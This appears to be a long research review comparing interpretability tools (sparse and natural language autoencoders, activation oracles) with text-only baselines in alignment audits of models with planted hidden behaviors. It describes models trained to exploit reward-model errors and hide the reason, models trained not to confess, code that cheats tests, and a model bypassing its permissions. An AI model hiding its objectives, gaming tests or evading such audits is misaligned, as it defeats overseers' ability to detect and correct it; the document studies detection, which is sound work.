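The table gives results for one common autoencoder design on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept, where chance is 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

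| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored nearly as well on interpretability as full training, at 0.88 compared with 0.90. The version with a frozen encoder did worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

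Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their random baselines match fully trained autoencoders depends on picking the best baseline for each measure. The frozen decoder comes closest to full training on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing, but no single baseline matches full training on every measure. Across all their models and designs, full training did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

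The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal while keeping each direction's cosine to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ with a feature at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.95, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score only fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

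A probing accuracy of 0.72 is much less impressive when completely random decoder directions reach 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone can inflate the score, since with 73,728 features some will match almost any concept by chance. The best autoencoder result on AxBench also came from searching thousands of features for a match. At a later layer of the same Gemma model, the editing score was between 0.49 and 0.51 for every version, trained or not, so it hardly measured the effect of training there. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the scores but don't conclude that autoencoders are useless.

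### Which benchmarks measure the quality of an autoencoder?

Chanin (2026) tested the benchmark scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by damaging a trained autoencoder. In one version, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the features, so each feature is active on the same texts as before but adds the wrong direction. Another version has random weights throughout, with a threshold that keeps the usual number of features active.

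| Version | Interpretability | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.790 | 0.881 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.881 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.694 | 0.745 | 0.291 |

Shuffling breaks the match between encoder and decoder, so the autoencoder no longer explains the model. The interpretability and probing scores don't change, because they depend only on when a feature is active, not on what it contributes to the model's output. The editing score falls sharply. It fell much less in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment because the encoder had adapted to the random directions during training.

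Random weights could score 0.694 even if their features aren't interpretable. If most test texts don't activate a feature, a model that always answers "no" will be right most of the time. The 0.694 is therefore a more useful baseline than zero for a trained autoencoder's 0.790.

Chanin also checked some of the scores against artificial data in which the true features are known. Probing scores agreed fairly well with how accurately 35 trained autoencoders had recovered those features. A test of removing spurious correlations did badly. It trains a classifier on data where, for example, every doctor is a man, then removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. An autoencoder with perfect features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 500 features, its score had a rank correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better autoencoders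 tended to score worse. Another test removes features to damage one classifier while leaving related ones intact. When it removed 50 or more features, autoencoders scored lower the longer they had trained.

The interpretability score couldn't be checked this way because artificial features have no text for a language model to describe. The score is repeatable, but that doesn't show that it measures interpretability. Over five runs on the same autoencoder, it varied by about 0.004, and Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs is enough to be meaningful.

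The most reliable benchmark in the study was a version of probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. It distinguished well between autoencoders of very different designs but poorly between variants of the same design, which is the comparison researchers usually need to make. These are also the datasets on which autoencoders failed to improve on ordinary classifiers.

### Finding concepts that nobody has named

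In all of these comparisons, someone chose the concept beforehand. A probe or a bag-of-words classifier needs labeled examples, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without them, so it might be useful even if the baselines beat it on every test of known concepts. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that people should use autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and stop using them to act on known ones.

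Lamsiyah and colleagues largely agree. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known and, for control, trying simple activation directions before using an autoencoder. They find autoencoders more compelling when a reusable set of fine-grained features supports discovery or comparison over many questions. Their argument about discovery is reasonable but has little measured evidence behind it so far, since it depends mainly on a paper by Peng and colleagues that they classify as a position paper.

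Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find labeling errors in CoLA, a dataset that labels English sentences as grammatical or not. An autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text was also active on many sentences labeled grammatical, and most of these turned out to be ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, they judged 25% of the labels wrong. The researchers later noticed that logistic regression on the raw activations could find the same kind of errors. On the mislabeled sentences, however, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because the autoencoder had never trained on the faulty labels.

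The other dataset asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. One feature predicted the answer with an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on periods and other punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. They also found the link to punctuation with logistic regression, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. Counting the last character of each text would have revealed the flaw without any model, but only if someone had thought to check it.

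In both cases the idea came from the autoencoder, and a method that needs less compute could then confirm it. This somewhat supports the discovery argument, although both searches began with a labeled dataset, which narrowed the features to inspect.

A search through features is also likely to turn up less because labels can be wrong and features can vary by chance between training runs. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one feature identified Italian examples with an AUC of 0.989 but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors", so nobody searching the labels for Italy would have found it. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start.

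Autoencoders may miss rare concepts altogether. Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An investigator would want help finding an unknown behavior that shows up in one conversation in 100,000, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no feature for it.

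A fair test of discovery also needs a text-only baseline, such as a language model that reads the same texts and lists what stands out. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't compare either of their discoveries with such a baseline. The comparison is possible in audits of models with planted behaviors, where the investigator doesn't know what to look for.

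## Auditing models with planted behaviors: interpretability tools against black-box questioning

In an alignment audit, investigators examine a model for hidden or unintended behaviors and goals. Nobody knows in advance which of these an ordinary model has, so researchers test auditing methods by planting a behavior and checking whether investigators can discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such an "auditing game" in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which three of four teams found the model's planted objective.

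Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that lists 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason. Because the training data describes the basis of this objective in plain words, an investigator who can search the data may hardly need to examine the model.

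Later versions of the game replaced the teams with AI agents, and the results give some idea of how much searching helps. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, an agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. It won 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the search were key to winning.

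However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the invented documents. They suggest it may have been little more than a complicated way to search for those documents. When they ran the game again with a newer agent, autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setup. An agent that could search only the pretraining data did well without any interpretability tool. It often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. A keyword search for the same phrase would probably have worked too. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse, because they expected the problem to be there and used most of their searches on that data.

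### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended the game to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, training "transcript" models on 3,000 conversations that show the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones, and "document" models on 40,000 invented reports of evaluations in which the behavior appeared. Document models then admitted to the behavior on about 51% of test prompts, and transcript models on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, either by fine-tuning them on cleaned-up answers or with KTO, a method that also penalizes the original confessions. They made one model for each combination of behavior, planting method and hiding method.

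The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under study, and it usually has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

Some of the tools work only from text:

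- Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with words the agent chooses.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message.
- Text completion makes the model continue a raw text, outside the chat format.
- Petri is an automated tester, and the agent can read its 50 most suspicious conversations with the model.

The first three also have a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results at once. The other tools use the model's activations, and include sparse autoencoder features, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict) and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

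| Tool added to ordinary chat | Works from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | text | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | text | 51.6% |
| None | text | 35.5% |
| The same three without scaffolding | text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | text | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | activations | 22.3% |

All three scaffolded tools beat every tool that uses activations. The best activation-based tools were activation oracles and steering with a vector derived from prefilled confessions, while autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. The agent can chat with the model in every configuration, so the table doesn't show how often ten guesses would by chance include a common behavior such as flattery.

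The results depend heavily on how the researchers trained each model:

| Planted with | Trained not to confess with | Average effect of activation tools | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fine-tuning | +6.7 points | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Fine-tuning | almost none | modest gain |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points | gain of at most 2.1 points |

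Scaffolded text completion succeeded about 85% of the time on document models. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on transcript models. Document models were trained on reports about their own behavior, so they may write more such reports when they continue raw text. If so, the tool is partly a way to search the training data through the model.

The scaffolded tools also had an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with whether a tool uses text or activations. The agent can give them a hint about what to test, and they then produce new prompts, while the autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools only return results from the same 50 general prompts each time. Those prompts are unlikely to reveal, for example, that a model behaves differently only with Anthropic researchers, and none of the activation tools helped find that behavior. Scaffolded user sampling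 found it in 15 of 16 runs on a document model and 14 of 16 on a transcript model, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### Why good evidence didn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether their output pointed to the planted behavior. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent.

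Agents never tried the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A scaffolded version helped by generating the prompts for them. It reliably revealed some behaviors in document models that agents with the ordinary version found only about 15% of the time.

Some tools misled agents. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those. Agents that read Petri's conversations questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents without them. They found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but a bias toward animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

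Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Its autoencoder features included one about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for this cheating. In conversations from Petri, another model became more and more enthusiastic, which was its planted behavior, but the agents took this for sycophancy. A more capable investigator might make fewer of these mistakes, so the ranking of tools may not hold for stronger agents.

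The autoencoder did help with one document model, which criticizes proposals to regulate AI. The agent discovered this behavior in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with autoencoder features about AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools. All 12 had been trained not to confess using fine-tuning rather than KTO, so some of the activation tools' trouble with KTO models could come from settings chosen for a different type of model.

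### Describing how two models differ

Developers may also want to know what changed between two versions of a model. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two automatic ways to find out. Both take two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts and produce statements such as "Model A uses more tables".

In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm then group similar differences, and Gemini summarizes each group in one statement. The autoencoder method runs all the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and picks the autoencoder features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. Gemini turns these features into statements.

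Neither method uses the activations of the models under comparison, so both are text-only. The experiment tests whether an autoencoder analyzes text better than a language model does, not whether access to the compared models' internals helps.

Kempf and colleagues judge the statements by three criteria. The first, generalization, is how well a statement holds on 500 new prompts. They measure it with two numbers. Frequency $f$ is the share of prompts where the behavior appears in at least one answer and a judge can say which answer shows it more. Accuracy $a$ is the share of those cases in which it is the model the statement names. Earlier work had combined the two into one score:

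$$\text{score}=f\,(2a-1)$$

A behavior that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. A behavior that appears in every case but identifies the right model only 55% of the time also scores 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1. The first is much more informative about how the models differ, so Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately.

The second criterion is interestingness, meaning how much the difference would matter if it were real. The third is the level of abstraction, which ranges from single words or symbols to general behavior. Three language models rate both from 1 to 5. The researchers tested three pairs of models: Qwen before and after training on risky financial advice, Gemma before and after training to assume that the user is a woman, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

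| Average score | Language model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, Gemma | 4.17 | 2.71 |

The methods performed about equally on generalization and interestingness, but the language model's statements were consistently more abstract. One of its statements was that the newer Gemini "uses tables", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which make up tables. The more abstract statement is easier to understand here, though abstract statements aren't necessarily better. Counting symbols in the answers confirmed that the newer version uses tables more often, in 13.9% of its answers compared with 0.7% of the older version's.

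Both methods found the risky advice, but only the language model detected that fine-tuning had cut the average answer from about 496 tokens to 68. A program that counts words would have found this too. Neither method found Gemma's assumption about gender. Gemma assumes the user is a woman when asked what to wear to a wedding, but few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out this behavior. On the 57 most suitable ones, both the original and the fine-tuned model assumed the user was a woman less than 7% of the time. No method that reads only these answers could have found a difference that hardly appears in them. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

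### Activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did use the models' internals and clearly beat questioning. They ran a model from before and after fine-tuning on $N$ = 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

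Here $h_{i,j}$ is the middle layer's activation at token $j$ of text $i$. The average difference is related to the fine-tuning data even though the web texts are not. The researchers interpreted it by converting it into likely words, and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary prompts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and the altered answers read like baking instructions.

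One model had learned to express a love of cats by training on number sequences from another model. Its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Searching its training data for cat-related words would have found nothing, because the data contained only numbers.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what 33 models had learned. The baseline agent had no activation results. It could send up to 50 prompts to both versions of each model, and it received their normal answers to the 20 prompts from the steering test.

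| Agent | Found the broad objective | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is a large win over an agent with ten times as many questions. The baseline did well only on models that hide a secret word while giving hints, because these models openly describe the game.

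But ordinary chat may not be the best text-only method. Twenty of the 33 models were trained on invented documents, and scaffolded text completion worked best on models trained this way in AuditBench. Having the models continue raw text might have closed much of the gap, although Minder and colleagues' documents state false facts about the world instead of describing the model's own behavior.

### Natural language autoencoders

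Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder represents an activation as a few short paragraphs of text, so nobody has to label features. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
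3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to get closer to the original.

The two models learn together to minimize the average error, $\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$, where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. In principle, the descriptions that minimize this error could be an unreadable code. To prevent that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalize it for moving too far from its starting point. The reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60–80% by the end. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French only slightly worsens the reconstructions, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

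In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a carrot, where the expected rhyme was "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, made related changes such as carrots to cheese, and used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the model made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something that affected the model's answer.

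The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, one named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on general themes and on claims that recur at several tokens. They also point out that a language model reading the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track the descriptions' quality, so those tests can't show whether the method adds anything to reading the text.

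The auditing game tests that better. An agent with the new autoencoder and ordinary chat could find the reward-model objective without searching any training data, which the researchers hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. Typically, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions that linked this to "known reward model biases". The new autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not those that searched only the pretraining data. It worked better than chat alone, chat with a sparse autoencoder, and searches that were often in the wrong place, but not better than searching the right documents.

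Two of the researchers' choices may have made it easier for the tool to win. They read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer turned up references to individual biases but not to reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave it too little weight. The tool didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found.

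It also requires a lot of compute. Training it for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics cards, not counting the first stage, and it generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes.

### When the model gives a false explanation

An interpretability tool can seem useful in an audit only because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training models to explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed properties. Each copy follows a hidden rule that depends on one to four of those properties.

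An agent sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and has to predict the rest. If $D$ is the set of ten decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it, the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

$I$ is the information about the decision that the tool's output adds to what the agent already has. If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with a margin of error of about two points.

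| Added to the ten decisions | Works from | True explanations | None | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | text | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | text | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | gradients | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Autoencoder features | activations and gradients | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | activations | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
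| Vote among possible rules | text | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

Asking the model works best when its explanation is true. When the explanation is false or missing, adding relevance patching, a refined gradient method, gains about four or five points over using the ten decisions alone. The autoencoder and the logit lens give no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching gave its highest scores to properties that affected the decision, while the logit lens's scores depended mostly on which property was being scored, whether or not the rule used it.

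The last row is a program that takes a vote among all the decision rules consistent with the ten examples. It never uses the model's internals, but with false explanations it scores within 0.2 points of relevance patching. The program has an advantage over the agents because it is given the form of the rules. Still, its score suggests that part of the gain from relevance patching could come from a better analysis of the same ten decisions. Relevance patching identified the relevant properties better than the vote did, so it provided some information that the vote missed.

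### Do planted behaviors leave unusually easy traces?

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found come from overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favoring that topic, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they computed the average difference between the tuned and original models' activations, then replaced the tuned model's component along that direction with the original model's. The tuned models then did worse on their fine-tuning data. Two of the three did better on ordinary web text, as expected if the bias was overfitting.

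Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. With equal amounts of both, the agents on average could no longer identify the broad objective. The models also learned the false facts less well, though this effect was much smaller for two of the three. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

AuditBench fits this pattern. Activation tools helped only on its document models, whose training documents were all about the planted behavior. They didn't help on its transcript models, which were trained on equal numbers of relevant and ordinary conversations. The two types of model also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

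Planting a behavior can also leave easily noticed traces in the text. Document models often confessed to the behavior before the researchers trained them not to, and training Qwen on risky financial advice made its answers much shorter. Some of AuditBench's KTO models added a made-up user reply after their answer, because about 11% of their training pairs contained a user's message by mistake. An auditor comparing these models with the original could easily have noticed the made-up replies before finding the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data and repeated their experiments.

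Easy traces can therefore favor either side, depending on which tool picks them up. A method that beats chat on a narrowly trained model may have found a side effect of the planting that a naturally learned behavior wouldn't have. On behaviors that nobody planted, activation-reading tools gave agents no advantage over reading the transcript, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would This Change Your Answer?*

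## Explaining behavior found in ordinary use: agents with tools against agents that only read the transcript

Nobody knows for certain why an ordinary model does something odd, so Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do when someone edits the prompt. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability.

The main example is a mistake by Gemma 3 27B. A user asked it to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first argument, rounds down and adds the second argument. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Perhaps the names "max" and "min" caused the error. If so, Gemma should get the range right when the parameters have other names.

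### How CHIVE investigates a behavior

Karvonen and colleagues built an automatic system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), to find and investigate such cases. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model gives 30 responses to each prompt. Each main run used 4,714 prompts, over 90% of them from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
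2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviors that occur at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting each behavior, which stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model counts how many show the behavior.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Only investigations with high scores go into the evaluation.

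An investigation costs about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the target model. The one on Gemma's mistake included these experiments:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
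| Added comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to find bugs in the function | 43% |

The parameter names clearly matter, and the rest of the script doesn't. But the agent's written report contains at least one mistake. The agent rejects the idea that Gemma was reluctant to point out a bug, on the grounds that the error persisted when the user asked for bugs. That request actually halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured rates as correct answers.

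### From experiments to test questions

Each test question gives a behavior, its usual rate, one edit, and the claim that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The request to find bugs changed it by 44 points, which is too close to the 30-point threshold to use.

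The wide gap between 15 and 50 guards against chance. If a behavior's true rate is 50% both before and after an edit, the difference between two samples of 30 responses has a standard deviation of about 13 points. The false claims are also plausible, because the investigating agent chose to test each edit.

The researchers removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed more than one thing, and results they couldn't reproduce. They also balanced the true and false claims. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of the original 4,433 claims.

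### Tool calls gave no advantage

A separate agent, the predictor, then estimates the probability that each claim is true. The baseline predictor sees only the transcript and the claim. The others can also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- With an activation oracle, the predictor picks a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about its activations.
- A natural language autoencoder describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
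- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per call.

The predictor can't edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment it has to predict. The table shows the AUC (chance is 0.5) on the Gemma claims for three predictors.

| Predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
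| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| + activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| + natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| + sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of the tools made Gemini's significantly worse. With Opus, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Another comparison in the paper, between two other predictors on a similar number of claims, had a margin of error of about ±0.02, so a benefit of 0.01 could have gone undetected here, but not a large one.

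The researchers tried several ways to make the tools help. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor a description of every token, so it couldn't choose the wrong tokens. They rewrote the prompts by hand, then used Claude Fable 5 to optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They also repeated the test on Qwen3-8B and on the unfiltered claims. No tool helped in any of these tests.

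The tools also didn't help when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before it answered. The baseline's AUC was higher on these transcripts, at 0.87. On the claims where the baseline was unsure, its AUC fell to 0.78. No tool helped there either, though there was plenty of room for improvement.

### Why the tools' outputs didn't help

The predictor took the tools' output into account. For Gemma's coding mistake, the natural language autoencoder produced the phrase "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause.

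Such help was rare because the outputs almost never connected a cause to its effect. They usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. For each of 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model check whether the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that this part of the prompt caused the behavior. It found such a statement for only three claims (0.6%), and for only 1.2% when it checked the descriptions of every token, not just those the predictor had chosen.

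Weaker hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, the hints predicted which claims were true with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-only predictor on the same claims. Adding the hints to that predictor's estimates raised its AUC by only 0.001.

When the predictor found no stated link, it often predicted that the edit wouldn't matter. More than 80% of the answer changes caused by the natural language autoencoder were in this direction. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, for a net loss of about two points.

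The predictor can be right or wrong when it infers that a detail doesn't matter because the descriptions of Gemma's activations don't mention it. Gemma once recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The descriptions didn't mention this limitation, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma that a chatbot has to reply in natural language wouldn't change the recommendation. In another case, Gemma wrote a story about an actor's secret charity work for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". The description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor concluded that the word didn't matter, but replacing it with "Fans" made the charity story disappear.

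In a third case, the tool distracted the predictor from evidence in the text. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and xqc is one. But the name came from a default value in the instructions for an unrelated tool, the only place in the prompt where it appeared. The transcript-only predictor found this, and a keyword search would have too.

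### Is the causal information in the activations?

The tools may have failed because activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, or because the tools don't extract it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found some support for the first explanation. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. A judge read a description of the model's activation and had to decide whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Giving the autoencoder more layers and earlier tokens to work from didn't make the judge more accurate, and neither did training the autoencoder beyond the first 100 steps, although both changes improved results on several other tests.

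*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found evidence for the second. In a similar experiment with two other models, a linear probe could tell from the activation whether a simple hint had caused the answer, but text from a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or the logit lens revealed little of this. The probe can't readily replace these tools, though, because it detects only one known kind of hint, and the behaviors CHIVE finds have thousands of different causes.

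### Does the result carry over to harder cases?

Anthropic, where three of the four CHIVE researchers work, uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about applying their result to that work.

One objection is that anyone who can sample the model can answer CHIVE's questions by running the edits, so people don't need interpretability tools for these questions. The researchers reply that a test must have known answers. If a tool fails on questions people can check, they have less reason to trust it on questions they can't.

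The tools might do better on more complicated behaviors. Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories, whereas a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. Karvonen and colleagues reply that failure on simple behaviors is not encouraging for complicated ones.

This answer is less convincing, because a complicated behavior may be easier for these tools to explain. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that oracles match or beat the best other methods on audits of fine-tuned models. There, an investigator can look in the activations for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, such as a secret word. An unspoken plan to deceive might stand out in the same way, but a parameter name already in the prompt doesn't.

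System cards often make claims about what a model believed, such as that it viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. CHIVE doesn't test such claims directly. Karvonen and colleagues answer that this claim is reassuring only if it implies that the model wouldn't have bypassed its permissions if it hadn't seen this as legitimate, which is a prediction about a changed situation. They think causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence for now.

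In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the post, Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, calls the test fair and says it lowered his opinion of the tools. But he expects interpretability to help most where experiments on the prompt are difficult. For instance, a model might avoid causing serious harm because it suspects it is being tested, and researchers may be unable to write a version of the prompt realistic enough to remove that suspicion.

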